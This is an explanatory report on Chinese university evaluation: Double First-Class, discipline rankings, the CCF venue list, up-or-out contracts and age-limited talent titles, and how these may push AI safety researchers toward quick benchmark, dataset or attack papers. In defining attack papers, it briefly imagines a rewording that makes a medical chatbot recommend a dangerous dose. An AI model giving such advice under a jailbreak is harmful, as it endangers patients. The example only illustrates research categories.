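# Chinese university evaluation systems and incentives toward rapidly publishable safety research

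## How are Chinese universities and their researchers evaluated?

In China, central ministries evaluate universities and their disciplines, universities evaluate departments, departments evaluate their staff, and supervisors and degree committees evaluate students. Funding, status, jobs and degrees depend on the results, and published papers have long been part of the evidence at every level. The system covers all fields of research. Whether it draws researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety toward projects they can finish and publish quickly is an open question.

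### From the ministries down to the student

China has more than 3,000 higher education institutions, according to Xinhua's *China seeks to foster distinctive strengths among universities* (2026). Since the 1990s, the state has concentrated its support on a small share of them. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) describes how two early schemes, Project 211 and Project 985, created three tiers, with 39 universities at the top, 73 in the middle and 1,124 ordinary ones at the bottom. Universities in the upper two tiers had, on average, about twelve times the budget of the rest.

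The current scheme is the Double First-Class programme, launched in 2015, which selects universities and disciplines that the state wants to make world-class. It runs in five-year phases, with 137 institutions in the first round and 147 in the second, announced in 2022 (China Daily, 2026). The education minister put total investment since 2016 at 167 billion yuan (Times Higher Education, *China sets new priorities for Double First-Class universities*, 2024). Gao Hang, a vice-dean at Renmin University, told China Daily that besides dedicated funding, members gain a better reputation and attract good students and staff more easily. Universities can also lose their place. When the second round began, officials warned 15 institutions that 16 of their disciplines had fallen behind, and a second failure means removal, according to the Australian Department of Education.

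The official method for the assessment behind these decisions is broad. *关于印发《“双一流”建设成效评价办法(试行)》的通知* (2020), issued by the education and finance ministries and the national planning commission, combines a university's own review, expert judgement and third-party assessment. Zou (2021), in *Guideline sets college evaluation criteria*, reported that rankings and numbers alone should no longer decide the outcome. Practice may be narrower. Fan (2026), the head of Tongji University's centre for education evaluation, writes in *新一轮“双一流”建设应“淡化身份”“纵向争先”* that the indicators are still mainly countable research measures. Fan adds that one listed discipline now gives a whole university Double First-Class status, so a weaker university has good reason to concentrate its resources on a single field. Fan writes as an advocate for abolishing the official list, but Ji, Wang and Zhou (2026), of Peking University's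 institute for education finance, make a related point in *从“985 工程”到“双一流”建设*. They write that the discipline rankings, paper counts, citations and journal grades that came with the big funding schemes have become common measures of research strength.

A centre under the Ministry of Education runs a separate national discipline evaluation, which rates whole disciplines, such as computer science or software engineering, at the universities that grant master's and doctoral degrees in them. The centre had completed four rounds since 2002 and was about to start the fifth when it issued *关于公布《第五轮学科评估工作方案》的通知* (2020). Ji and colleagues observe that the state increasingly relies on these indicators when it allocates resources.

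*第三轮学科评估指标体系框架* sets out the indicators for the third round, whose data ran to the end of 2011. A discipline earned credit for academicians, holders of talent titles (competitive honours for individual researchers, such as Changjiang Scholar), major grants and prizes, and the quality of its doctoral theses. For papers, assessors added up other researchers' citations of a few selected works and counted recent articles in *Science* and *Nature*. In computing they also counted papers at "A-class conferences", though that entry does not name a list. They counted papers per head only in the humanities, social sciences, management, art and sport, so in computing, at this level, the venue already mattered more than the total. The fifth-round plan, *第五轮学科评估工作方案*, puts the training of students first and combines numbers with expert judgement of representative works.

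According to Ji and colleagues, the central government makes local governments and universities compete for projects, and each university then makes its departments and scholars compete in turn. Outside funding is allocated by discipline, but departments manage the people and divide up the resources. The two don't always match, since a department may house several disciplines and a discipline may span several departments. Ji and colleagues consider this mismatch worst in basic, emerging and interdisciplinary fields, which need long-term, stable support across departments. They do not discuss AI safety, but it plausibly belongs among these fields.

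Departments' expectations of their staff depend a good deal on the university's standing. Liu (2020) outlines the differences in *China's SCI-indexed publications*. Institutions with little research strength may check only whether a paper is in the Science Citation Index (SCI), a database of selected journals. Those in the middle also look at citations and at the journal's rank by impact factor, the average number of citations that its recent articles receive in a year. Leading universities tend to keep their own lists of approved journals. Almost all of them also use peer review, especially for promotion. Liu's article is an opinion piece that does not draw on a survey of departments, so it is more useful for showing the range of practices than for judging how common each one is. In a newer comment, *分类评价能否重塑高校竞争逻辑*, Chen (2026) similarly finds that promotion rules at application-oriented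 universities, which are less research-heavy, still favour paper counts and government-funded projects.

Liu notes that many graduate students had to publish SCI papers to graduate. In computing, degree committees also wrote their own lists of publication venues. Tsinghua University (2019) adopted one that sorts conferences and journals into grades A and B and encourages students to aim for grade A first. A single student paper with the right names on it, published in the right venue, can help with a degree, a supervisor's promotion, a department's targets and a university's ranking. A venue can therefore become important to everyone involved without any office ordering people to publish there.

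National policy on evaluating universities is now changing. The State Council's June 2026 education plan promises a new Double First-Class round, with more universities in strategic fields and evaluation matched to each goal (Yang, 2026, *《教育发展“十五五”规划》发布 分类推进高校改革*). A guideline issued in September sorts institutions into research, application and skills types and, Xinhua reports, adjusts the criteria for each.

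### Why computer science needed another list

The SCI suits most of the natural sciences, where major results appear in journals. But computer scientists publish more than 60% of their results in conference proceedings, according to a 2019 estimate cited in *The Importance of Conference Proceedings in Research Evaluation* (Kochetkov, Birukou and Ermolayeva, 2020). Reviewers assess these submissions as full papers, and at the best conferences they reject most of them.

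*Beyond Journals* (Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues, 2026), a study of Hungarian computer science, gives three reasons why the field publishes at conferences. Companies use the big conferences to review a year's most important results in a few days. Researchers meet there, get quick reactions and find collaborators. Conferences also announce their deadlines in advance, which makes publication fast and predictable. Tapolcai and colleagues write that this reliance on conferences left the field largely "invisible" in evaluation systems built around journals.

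Web of Science, the wider database to which the SCI belongs, makes matters worse by keeping conference papers in a separate index, and even very selective conferences get no official impact factor. *Impact Factors for Computer Science Conferences* (Eickhoff, 2023) calculated equivalent figures for 88 leading conferences by dividing the citations that their 2020 and 2021 papers received in 2022 by the number of those papers. ICLR, a machine learning conference, scored 48.87, level with high-ranking journals. The calculation used Google Scholar, which includes citations from preprints, so the true equivalent is probably lower, but it would have to be far lower to justify giving ICLR papers no credit.

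Chinese universities that relied on the SCI therefore had to find another way to credit their computer scientists, and some set their own rules. In October 2010 the computing degree committee at Harbin Institute of Technology (2010) ruled that a doctoral student's paper at a top conference would count as one in an international journal, though not a top international journal. A paper at an "important" conference would count as one in a first-grade domestic journal. The committee attached its own list of conferences, with grades taken from outside rankings. The China Computer Federation's list of recommended conferences and journals, known as the CCF list, grades them A, B or C and offers a common standard in place of such local ones.

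### How paper counting arose

In the 1980s, Chinese institutions began to judge research by whether it was indexed in Web of Science. Quan and colleagues trace cash rewards for publication to Nanjing University's physics department, which began paying scholars 25 US dollars per indexed paper around 1990. By the middle of the decade, the payment had risen to between 60 and 120 dollars. Nanjing led the country in indexed papers for seven years in a row, and other universities copied its evaluation rules and payments. More indexed papers served both scholars, who wanted promotion, and their universities, which wanted higher totals for rankings and funding applications.

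Quan and colleagues collected 168 policies for rewarding publications in the natural sciences, engineering and medicine, issued by 100 universities between 1999 and 2016. Rewards for a single paper ranged from $30 to $165,000. The average reward for an article in *Nature* or *Science* rose from $26,212 in 2008 to $43,783 in 2016, several times a professor's yearly salary. Most policies paid only the first author. Ordinary universities paid more per paper than elite ones, although they had far less money. In 2016, an article in the large open-access journal *PLOS One* earned an average of $1,661 at an ordinary university and $401 at one in the top tier. The sample includes only policies the researchers could find, many of them on university websites, and its ordinary universities were stronger than is typical.

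Early policies often paid researchers a flat rate for any indexed paper, or multiplied a basic sum by the journal's impact factor. From 2013, most policies in force sorted journals into ranked bands and paid by band. Between 2002 and 2015, Zhejiang University raised its reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* from 6,000 dollars to 45,000 and cut its reward for one in *PLOS One* from 900 dollars to nothing. Universities had shifted their focus from how many papers a scholar published to where they appeared, so researchers who wanted the money had to consider the venue first.

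Liu counted 137,000 Chinese articles and reviews in the SCI for 2010 and 482,000 for 2019, an increase of 252%. The American total rose by 31% over the same period, from 304,000 to 400,000, and China overtook the United States in 2018. Chinese papers from 2009 to 2019 were cited an average of 10.92 times, compared with a world average of 12.68.

The payments may well have contributed to the growth in China's indexed papers, but the spending and publication totals don't show how much. Quan and colleagues come close to crediting the payments with the growth, but they did not test whether universities that paid more went on to publish more. Other changes could also explain the growth. Chinese spending on research and development rose almost 33-fold between 1995 and 2013, while the country's indexed papers rose about 17-fold, and Liu points out that the SCI itself added more and more journals.

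The sums above describe the years before 2020, when the education and science ministries issued a document to stop SCI-based evaluation.

### Safety research and the claim about incentives

Safety research means technical work on preventing harmful or unintended behaviour by AI systems. It includes alignment (getting a system to do what people intend), robustness (keeping it reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile), evaluation, and content safety, which deals with harmful or forbidden output. Three types of paper matter most for the argument about incentives, and chatbots that answer medical questions can illustrate all three.

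A benchmark paper mainly provides a test set and the scores of existing models on it. For example, researchers might write 2,000 questions to which a careless answer could injure someone, put them to twenty chatbots and report how often each one answers safely. A dataset paper mainly provides data for training or studying models. Researchers might ask doctors to compare thousands of pairs of answers and mark the more dangerous one in each pair, so that others can train a chatbot to avoid such answers. An attack paper presents a way to make a model fail or misbehave, usually with a success rate. Researchers might find a rewording that gets a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose it would otherwise refuse to discuss, and report that it works on 70% of attempts. A paper can be more than one of these types, and papers of any type can be excellent or poor.

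The claim about incentives is that evaluation rules lead researchers to prefer certain venues, and that wanting to publish in those venues leads them to prefer certain projects, including benchmarks, datasets and attacks. Quan and colleagues describe a similar case in crystallography. A Professor Gao at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in one journal and collected more than half of all the cash rewards that the university paid between 2004 and 2009. For five years his laboratory looked for new crystal structures and reported them to that journal. The case fits the claim closely, but it involves one researcher in another science under a cash scheme, and he may have chosen the work because it interested him.

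Evaluation rules could change where researchers publish, and through that what they work on, but each effect needs its own evidence. A department's rulebook can establish what the department rewards, but only publication records can show whether its researchers moved toward the rewarded venues, ideally by comparison with a time or place with different rules. Even a clear move would not show that the research itself changed, because a group can send the project it was already doing to a different conference.

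## Which publications count under the CCF list?

Evaluators of computer scientists at Chinese universities mostly reward publications in venues on the CCF list. The China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional society, published the first edition in 2010. The seventh dates from March 2026, according to NeverGpDzy's *CCF Recommended International Academic Conferences and Journals, 7th Edition* (2026), a personal website that hosts a copy. The federation has no authority over university hiring or promotion, so its grades matter only as far as universities choose to use them.

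### How the federation makes the list

In the preface to the third edition of its list (*中国计算机学会推荐国际学术会议和期刊目录*), the China Computer Federation (2013) described how it made the revision. Its academic committee began work in April 2012, using suggestions it had received over the previous year. The committee set up ten working groups for the list, which covers ten fields, including network and information security, artificial intelligence, and human-computer interaction. After discussing the groups' proposals, the committee posted a draft on the federation's website on 10 January 2013 and invited comments for a week.

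A final review committee met on 18 January. For disputed venues, it received researchers' conflicting opinions and what the federation called objective data. Its members agreed unanimously on the journals and on the grade B and C conferences. For grade A conferences, they discussed the proposed additions and the existing entries that people had questioned, then voted. The federation's president and secretary-general attended as observers and did not vote.

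The grades therefore come from a committee's judgement rather than a formula. The preface does not say how large a majority was needed or what data members saw. Outsiders had little time to influence the result, since the final committee met as soon as the week of comments ended. The federation acknowledged that scholars disagreed about some of the 261 journals and 313 conferences, and said it had tried to follow the majority of researchers while keeping a balance between fields. Balancing fields could disadvantage one with more strong conferences than its neighbours, as machine learning arguably has today.

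The same preface defines the three grades:

- **A** is for the very few top venues in the world, where the federation encourages Chinese scholars to break through.
- **B** is for well-known and very important venues with significant academic influence, to which it encourages them to submit.
- **C** is for important venues that the international research community recognises.

The federation gave few conferences its top grade, A. In systems, networking and security combined, 13 of 125 conferences received it. Even a C was a mark of approval, because many conferences had no grade.

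The federation wrote that the list represented only its own view and might not fully reflect the consensus among computer scientists. From the start, it recommended the list as a reference for universities and research institutes evaluating academic work, but it left each institution to decide how much weight to give the grades.

The federation rarely revises the list. It decided in January 2021 to start work on the sixth edition, dated 2022, and released it in March 2023. That edition added 19 journals and 19 conferences, raised the grades of three journals and six conferences, and removed only a handful of titles, some of which had closed. The seventh edition followed in 2026, so a conference founded just after the 2023 release would have waited three years for any chance of a grade, which is a long time in a field as young as AI safety.

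However, new venues can join the list at any rank. A copy of the 2022 edition on East China Normal University's website marks the changes since 2019 in colour, and its key describes the new venues as having applied directly for an A, B or C.

### Grades of the main venues for safety papers

Researchers can publish safety work at conferences on machine learning, natural language processing, computer vision, general AI or security. The table lists the grades of thirteen of the best-known conferences.

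| Conference | Field | CCF grade | Date of grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) | Machine learning | A | 2026 |
| ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning) | Machine learning | A | 2026 |
| ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations) | Machine learning | A | 2026 |
| ACL (Association for Computational Linguistics) | Language | A | 2026 |
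| EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing) | Language | B | 2026 |
| CVPR (Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition) | Vision | A | 2026 |
| ICCV (International Conference on Computer Vision) | Vision | A | 2026 |
| AAAI (AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence) | General AI | A | 2026 |
| IJCAI (International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence) | General AI | B | 2026 |
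| CCS (Computer and Communications Security) | Security | A | 2013 |
| IEEE S&P (Symposium on Security and Privacy) | Security | A | 2013 |
| USENIX Security | Security | A | 2013 |
| NDSS (Network and Distributed System Security) | Security | A | 2025 |

The first nine grades come from *CCF评级AI方向整理*, an online copy of the AI and human-computer interaction sections. The copy does not name its edition, but two of its grades, an A for ICLR and a B for IJCAI, match only the seventh edition. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, a page of deadlines for 2026 and 2027, also lists ICLR as a conference the federation recommends. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026) reports that the federation lowered IJCAI from A in the months before August 2026.

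The security grades are older and don't come from the seventh edition, so readers who need current grades will need to check that edition. In the third edition, the federation put CCS, S&P and USENIX Security in grade A and NDSS in grade B. NDSS has since moved up, and China University of Petroleum (UPC, 2025) included it among the grade A conferences in a June 2025 list of deadlines.

Most of the best-known outlets for safety work are grade A. EMNLP is an important exception, because much research on the behaviour of language models suits a language conference. A group with such a paper could choose between ACL and EMNLP by subject, timing or chances of acceptance. In a department that rewards only grade A, it would have a strong reason to try ACL first.

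### ICLR's late arrival

ICLR papers had no CCF grade until 2026, when the conference entered the list at grade A. Its earlier omission was strange for one of the three main machine learning conferences, given the citation figures that Eickhoff calculated for it. The earliest editions left ICLR out because it first took place in 2013, a few months after the third edition appeared. It is unclear why the federation also left it out of the 2019 and 2022 editions.

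The gap would have mattered most in departments that followed the list strictly. An author there could have received less credit for a paper at one of the most competitive machine learning conferences than for one at a grade C conference. Other departments could make exceptions or keep their own lists, as Harbin Institute of Technology had done in 2010.

The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI), which publishes its own list with grades A, B and C, rated ICLR differently from CCF. In a version of the list arranged by field, CAAI puts ICLR in grade A for machine learning, alongside ICML and COLT, a conference on learning theory. CCF puts COLT in grade B. A paper's grade can therefore depend on which society's list a department uses.

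The CAAI gives its top grade to more conferences and journals than the CCF does in the AI section of its list. In *中国人工智能学会(CAAI)推荐国际学术期刊和会议目录*, Li counts 28 grade A conferences out of 158 (18%), a share close to that in the CCF's AI section, which has 7 out of 43 (16%). Li also counts 40 grade A journals, including *Nature Communications* and *Nature Machine Intelligence*, while the CCF's AI section has only four. The comparison is inexact because the CAAI's list also covers databases, robotics, chips and brain science.

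Both societies also grade their own publications. In its 2024 edition, the CAAI put its International Conference on Artificial Intelligence in grade A, alongside AAAI and ACL. The CCF grades its own venues in AI and human-computer interaction lower, with a journal on pervasive computing at B and conferences on Chinese language processing and extended reality at C. These grades don't prove that either society favoured itself, but a society that sets grades has an obvious interest in helping its own venues attract papers, and a university that adopts the grades takes on the risk of that bias.

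### How a recommendation becomes a rule

A university can give the federation's grades force by citing them in its own documents. Peking University's intelligence discipline, for instance, recognises the A and B venues in the "latest edition" of the CCF list, along with some others. Because of that wording, the federation's revisions apply there automatically. ICLR began to qualify when the seventh edition came out. IJCAI moved from A to B in that edition and still qualified, but it would have stopped qualifying in a department that accepted only grade A.

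For university staff, the evidence is less direct. Leiphone, a technology news site, writes that CCF grades bear directly on promotion and performance reviews at Chinese universities. The journal IRRJ (2026) wrote in a social media post that Chinese universities often do not "count" publications in unlisted venues. Neither quotes a rule or names a university, and IRRJ has an interest in the matter because it wants submissions from China. The two accounts agree, and they make it likely that the practice is common. They don't show how many grade A papers a candidate needs, or whether a department would accept something else. Practice probably varies a good deal with a university's standing, as Liu's account suggests.

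Researchers' everyday use of the grades is easier to observe. A publications page at Northeastern University in Shenyang lists Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), *RegionCache*, a paper from IJCAI 2026, with "CCF B" after the conference's name. The neighbouring entry, from a database conference, has "CCF A". UPC's list of deadlines puts the CCF grade in the first column, before the conference's name. As early as 2013, the federation thanked the many scholars and graduate students who had sent suggestions about the list. Students had little reason to send suggestions unless the grades affected them.

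Employers use the grades too. The World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai launched an academic conference, WAICA, in July 2026. Jin (2026), in *姚期智领衔、首度亮相WAIC的学术平台，为何刚出道就对标A类论文*, reports that Tencent, SenseTime, MiniMax and other companies agreed to favour its student authors when recruiting, giving first authors the same advantage as students with a CCF-A paper. WAICA accepted 57 of 282 valid submissions, about 20%, but had no record from earlier years. Its organisers could offer students nearly the value of a CCF-A paper without waiting for the federation to grade the conference. The agreement covers jobs and internships at the companies and doesn't bind any university.

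The list has also gained some recognition abroad. In October 2026, Xinhua reported that OpenAlex, a free database of academic literature, had included it in a collection of 27 lists of trusted journals. Xinhua presented this as progress toward a Chinese evaluation system less dependent on a few international companies. OpenAlex's decision is some evidence that the listed venues are sound, but not evidence about whether universities should judge researchers by the venues' grades.

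### What earns little or no credit

In the third edition of its list, the federation applied conference grades only to full or regular papers. It excluded short papers, posters, demonstrations, technical briefs and summaries, and it left magazines out of the journal sections.

Papers at workshops attached to a big conference are unlikely to count either, although the preface does not mention them. These workshops are small meetings on a single subject, often held just before or after the main programme, and they have their own reviewers. A NeurIPS workshop paper therefore does not get the conference's A. In 2013 the federation did grade some independent workshops, giving a B to one on cryptographic hardware and a C to one on hot topics in security. A safety workshop could in principle get a grade too, but until then its papers would not count.

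The CCF list excludes preprints, forum posts and software because the federation grades only conferences and journals. A preprint earns no CCF credit until a listed venue accepts a version of it, even if alignment researchers have discussed it for a year. Developers of a widely used tool for testing models can earn credit for a paper about it in a listed venue, but not for fixing faults, answering users' questions or keeping the tool working with new models. A university may reward such work in other ways, for example through its own rules on software or prizes.

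Maintaining a benchmark illustrates the problem. Suppose a group publishes the medical benchmark from the earlier example at NeurIPS and earns an A. A year later, some of the questions have leaked into training data, medical guidance has changed, and a few of the original answers have proved wrong. The group could replace the bad questions and test the latest chatbots. Hospitals and developers might find the revised version more useful than the first, but the group would earn a second grade only if reviewers judged the revision new enough for another full paper. If only the list mattered, the group would probably be safer spending its time on a different benchmark.

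### Safety work without a listed venue

The federation grades venues rather than topics, so an alignment paper at ICML gets the same A as a paper there on speeding up image recognition. The list does not penalise safety research as such, and a researcher whose safety work suits a large conference need not give it up to satisfy a department. Outside machine learning and security, the online copy of the grades also lists CHI and CSCW, two conferences on how people use computers, at A. Either could suit a study of why users trust a chatbot's bad advice.

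Several venues with an interest in safety are missing, however. The copy's sections on AI and human-computer interaction do not include:

- FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency
- AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society
- COLM, a conference on language models that began in 2024
- *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal

TMLR's older sister, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, has an A. The CAAI's 2024 edition includes TMLR, but only at C.

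These gaps may matter little for an ordinary experimental paper, because its authors can send it to NeurIPS or ICML instead. They probably matter more for work that does not fit easily into a machine learning conference, which might include a long argument about what a safety test can establish, a study that combines technical and legal questions, or a careful attempt to repeat someone else's experiment. A researcher could still publish such work elsewhere, but would have less to put forward in a department that counted CCF papers. The list does not show how often researchers abandon projects for this reason. Interviews with authors and records of where they first sent their papers would help answer that question.

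A separate category for safety would not necessarily solve the problem. The CAAI's list has one, for AI ethics, safety and governance, but it is the smallest of the eleven categories that Li counts, with 7 of 418 entries. Five are journals, two of them graded A, and the other two entries are conferences, both graded C. In a department that used this list and rewarded only grades A and B, a researcher who wanted to present safety work at a conference would still have to choose one from another category.

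## What do promotion, talent titles and grants reward?

Lin, a hypothetical computer scientist who works on AI safety, finishes his doctorate at 28, spends three years at a university abroad and joins a leading Chinese university at 31. To become a full professor there, he has to pass contract reviews and win competitive grants, and a national talent title would speed his promotion. Most of these reviews, grants and titles have a deadline or an age limit.

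### The first contract

Lin would probably start on an up-or-out contract (*feisheng jizou*), a fixed-term appointment that ends unless he wins promotion in time. These contracts usually last five to six years, according to *同济大学取消“长聘制”* (Beijing News, 2026). Tongji University in Shanghai gives new staff six years, according to *知名985，打破铁饭碗？* (Sun, 2026). They can apply for a tenured post after three years and must leave if they have not got one by the end of the sixth. Tongji also reviews them every three years, so Lin would be reviewed halfway through his contract.

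Tsinghua University introduced the first contracts of this kind in 1993. The aim was to end guaranteed jobs and promotion by seniority, according to *“全员非升即走”之外，还需要做些什么* (Jiang, 2026). Sun cites research from early 2025 that found more than 100 universities had a tenure system, including about 70% of those in the Double First-Class programme. Many others still hire on older permanent terms. Tongji has staff on both systems and lets some on the older terms switch to the tenure system, which pays more. A professor there told Sun that most had stayed on the older terms because of the pressure.

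According to a Beijing News editorial, administrators set most of the criteria for a final evaluation like Lin's, and these cover the number of papers, the rank of the journals, research projects and grant money. Teaching is measured mainly by classroom hours. In computing, the rank of a venue often means its CCF grade. The editorial does not compare actual contracts, but one public contract fits its description.

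*一辈子当讲师的人* (Xu, 2026) describes Cheng Jian, an education researcher who joined a Shanghai university in 2014. To stay beyond five years, he needed one national-level research project and two papers in leading journals. He did not apply for a project in his first year, when he was planning his wedding. He later thought this had been his best chance, because his doctoral supervisor sat on that year's review panel. He never won a national project, and in 2019 he left for a provincial university and repaid 170,000 yuan of his settling-in allowance. Under a contract like his, good papers can't make up for a missing grant, so a researcher also has to propose work that a funding panel will like.

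There appear to be no national figures on how many people fail, and counting them would be hard because researchers who expect to fail have good reason to leave before the final review. A tenured professor at another university in eastern China told Sun that those who fail seldom accept a different kind of post and more often go on teaching and doing research at a lower-ranked or more remote university.

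Liu Sida (2026), in *非升即走制度的历史演变与现代困境*, argues that such moves are part of what makes the Chinese version harsh. He traces up-or-out to a New York law firm in the late nineteenth century. American universities adopted it in the mid-twentieth century to screen candidates for permanent jobs, which were meant to protect academic freedom. He thinks it worked tolerably well there because people who failed could find posts at universities of similar standing. Chinese universities form a steeper hierarchy, and their administrators have added approval steps and caps on the share of candidates who can succeed. Under a cap, Lin could meet every written requirement and still lose to a colleague with more papers, so he could not be sure how many would be enough.

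*'Up-or-out' rule ebbs at universities* (Zou, 2025) reports, however, that a growing number of universities promise not to use these contracts for new staff. The Ocean University of China's promise covers recruits whom it appoints as professors under a programme for high-level talent, while Hangzhou Dianzi University's covers all posts, according to Beijing News. In October 2026, the Shanghai Institute of Technology announced that it would no longer consider grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) when deciding whether to keep new staff. *上海一高校明确：不实行“非升即走”* (Yuan, 2026) adds that the university has also ended its general rewards for papers and patents. It made the announcement at a forum for young scholars from around the world, where it presumably hoped to recruit some of them. This suggests that other universities do tie jobs to grants.

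### Grants and titles by age

The NSFC is China's main funder of basic research. Its entry-level grant for young scientists, the obvious first grant for Lin to apply for, pays about 300,000 yuan over three years. Men must apply before they turn 35 and women before they turn 40.

The talent titles rank above this grant. The NSFC and the Ministry of Education award the best-known ones. The NSFC's titles are formally research grants, but universities and researchers treat winning one as a personal honour. The table lists the titles roughly in the order in which a scientist would try for them. The numbers of awards are approximate. The NSFC figures are for the early 2020s, while the ministry's come from its plans in the 2010s, so its current totals may be higher.

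| Title | Awarding body | Upper age limit | Awards a year | What the award pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent Young Scholars (overseas) | NSFC | 40 | No public list | 1–3 million yuan for research over three years |
| Excellent Young Scholars (domestic) | NSFC | 38 for men, 40 for women | 600 | 2 million yuan for research over three years |
| Young Changjiang Scholar | Ministry of Education | 38 in science and engineering | 200 | 100,000 yuan a year in extra pay for three years |
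| Distinguished Young Scholars | NSFC | 45 for men, 48 for women | 400 | 4 million yuan for research over five years |
| Changjiang Scholar | Ministry of Education | 45 in science and engineering | 150 | 200,000 yuan a year in extra pay for five years |

The overseas award exists to bring researchers to China. The Shanghai government's *Tongji University opens applications for new round of Excellent Young Scholars Fund* (2025) sets out that year's conditions. Applicants had to be born on or after 1 January 1985, hold a doctorate, and have spent at least 36 consecutive months after the doctorate in a formal teaching or research post abroad. Lin's three years abroad would just meet that last requirement. Posts at corporate research centres counted as well as those at universities, which matters in AI because companies do much of the research.

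Universities commonly supplement the award with a higher salary, start-up money, laboratory space and extra places for doctoral students, all negotiated individually. They have an incentive to do so because the national discipline evaluation has given departments credit for the title holders they employ. For an AI researcher, the extra students may matter more than the higher salary, because students run most of the experiments. Winning a title at 37 can therefore make it easier to publish enough to win the next one at 44.

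Every title has an age limit, so researchers need their work to be recognized before they reach it. Panels look at what applicants have achieved and how other researchers have received it. If Lin publishes an important result at 36 and other researchers take five years to appreciate it, the recognition will come too late for the Excellent Young Scholars award. The result could still help him win the Distinguished award, but by then he would be competing against people who have had a title and its resources for several years.

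In 2025 the NSFC renamed its domestic grants for young scientists as categories of a single Young Scientists Fund. The Distinguished Young Scholars grant became category A, the Excellent Young Scholars grant category B, and the entry-level grant category C. "Category B" sounds much less like an honour than "Excellent Young Scholar", so researchers may be less inclined to use it as a title.

The renaming probably did little by itself to weaken the grants as titles. The NSFC kept the three levels, the age limits and the large differences in funding. Deans who used to pay more for a Distinguished Young Scholar can see that category A is the same award. The overseas version kept its name, and the Shanghai government was still advertising it as the Excellent Young Scholars Fund in August 2025. Comparing university job advertisements from before and after the renaming would show whether employers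 now offer category A and B winners less. Other official rules limit the use of titles in evaluation more directly.

### How the deadlines combine

Lin joined at 31. His mid-term review comes at 34, and his last chance at a category C grant follows soon after. His contract ends at 37, just before he becomes too old for category B and Young Changjiang. He therefore faces five deadlines in seven years. The next two, for category A and Changjiang Scholar, do not come until he is 45.

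Suppose Lin wants to know whether a training method that makes a language model honest still works on later, more capable models. The study needs four years because he has to wait for those models to exist. If he starts on arrival, he finishes at 35, with nothing to show at the mid-term review or in his category C application. He then has about two years to publish and get other researchers interested before the university decides whether to keep him. If the method doesn't work, or reviewers reject the paper twice, he may have no time for a second attempt.

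Four one-year projects would be much safer, because one or two could fail and he would still have papers for the mid-term review, the grant panel and the final decision. The timing of these evaluations and the uncertainty of research make short projects safer even if no rule mentions them.

Lin can work around the problem. He might publish one paper on the models available in his second year and another when newer models come out, or give the long study to one student while the others work on quicker projects. The deadlines mainly limit how long he can go without a visible result, so they matter most for work that can't be divided, such as a difficult proof or an experiment that has no publishable result until it is finished. They also matter more to a new assistant professor with two students than to a title holder with twenty.

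A woman on the same path would have two more years for category B and three more for category A. She would have until 40 to win a category C grant, but her contract would still end when she was 37 unless her university extended it.

### What researchers do around tenure and titles

The best evidence on behaviour around tenure comes from the United States. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Jones, Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2024) followed more than 12,000 academics in 15 disciplines. Their publication rate typically rose sharply in the years before tenure and peaked just before it. The rate then stayed high in laboratory fields such as biology and chemistry, but fell substantially in fields without laboratories, such as mathematics and sociology.

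After tenure, academics also produced more novel and risky research, but fewer of their papers became highly cited. This fits with people putting off risky projects until their jobs are safe. But by the time they get tenure, researchers are also older, better known and busier with other duties, any of which could change what they work on. American departments also rely more on outside experts' opinions than on a fixed list of papers and grants, so the effect may be larger or smaller in China.

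The drop in highly cited papers makes long-term work harder to encourage, because a panel that counted citations would have concluded that many of these academics were getting worse just as their research became more adventurous. The panel might well have blamed tenure for reducing their effort.

*Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China* (2024) compared young scientists who moved to China with a talent title with matched scientists who had similar records before the move but came without a title. Afterwards, the title holders published about one more paper a year and received about 18% more citations a year. The citation gap was small at first and widened over the next five or six years, probably because new arrivals spend their early years hiring students and buying equipment.

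Winners may have published more because a title brings money and students. Or the selection panels may have spotted promise that did not yet show in the publication records used for matching, in which case the winners would have done better anyway. The study is evidence about how much people publish after they win, but much weaker evidence about whether they chose different topics in order to win. Testing whether they did would require data from the years before an award, ideally comparing researchers close to the age limit with slightly younger ones who had more time to apply.

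No study seems to have followed Chinese computer scientists through an up-or-out contract and measured how long their projects lasted. The American results make it plausible that Lin would take more risks after 37, if his job really was secure by then.

### Tongji and the end of secure tenure

On 31 July 2026, Tongji announced that it would no longer sign long-term employment agreements. Tenured staff now face a full review every six years, with an interim review after three. Sun lists lower pay, a lower post, a transfer and loss of the job among the possible consequences of failure. *“长聘”不稳了？* (Luo, Fan and Xu, 2026) reports that the rules also cover people who already had tenure and older staff on permanent terms. Tenured academics make up more than a third of Tongji's faculty. After the notice drew national attention, the university put it behind a login.

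Many reports overstated this as the abolition of tenure. Guo (2026) points out in *从同济“不再签长聘协议”说起* that Tongji's recruitment pages for 2026 still offered tenured professorships. The university had already been reviewing its tenured staff every five years under rules from 2019. Several Tongji academics told Sun that colleagues were fairly calm, and a professor on the older permanent terms said that nobody on those terms would lose their job over one failed review. Academics at universities in Beijing and Zhejiang said that their employers had long held similar reviews every three to six years, but had announced them in meetings and internal documents. Chau (2026) agrees in *If China ends tenure, will its research excellence suffer?* that long-term posts have not formally disappeared, but she considers the change fundamental because the post itself now comes up for renewal.

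Supporters of the change argue first that it is fairer. Zhejiang Xuanchuan (2026), a commentary outlet of the provincial party's propaganda department, argues in *取消“长聘”背后的深层难题* that a minority of academics stop making an effort once they have a senior post. It says they keep positions that younger colleagues need, while those colleagues go through one strict assessment after another.

Zhang (2026), in *高校“铁饭碗”早已打破*, adds that lifelong posts should have ended long ago. The education ministry called for this in 1999, and a 2002 policy directed public institutions to put staff on contracts. Yet many universities' reviews rarely affect anyone's post or pay. Zhang writes that weak departments often resist change the most, so they stagnate while strong ones keep renewing themselves. But he also wants people who have passed a strict selection to have job security, so that they can take on long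 and risky research. He argues that a system that only weeds people out just creates pressure.

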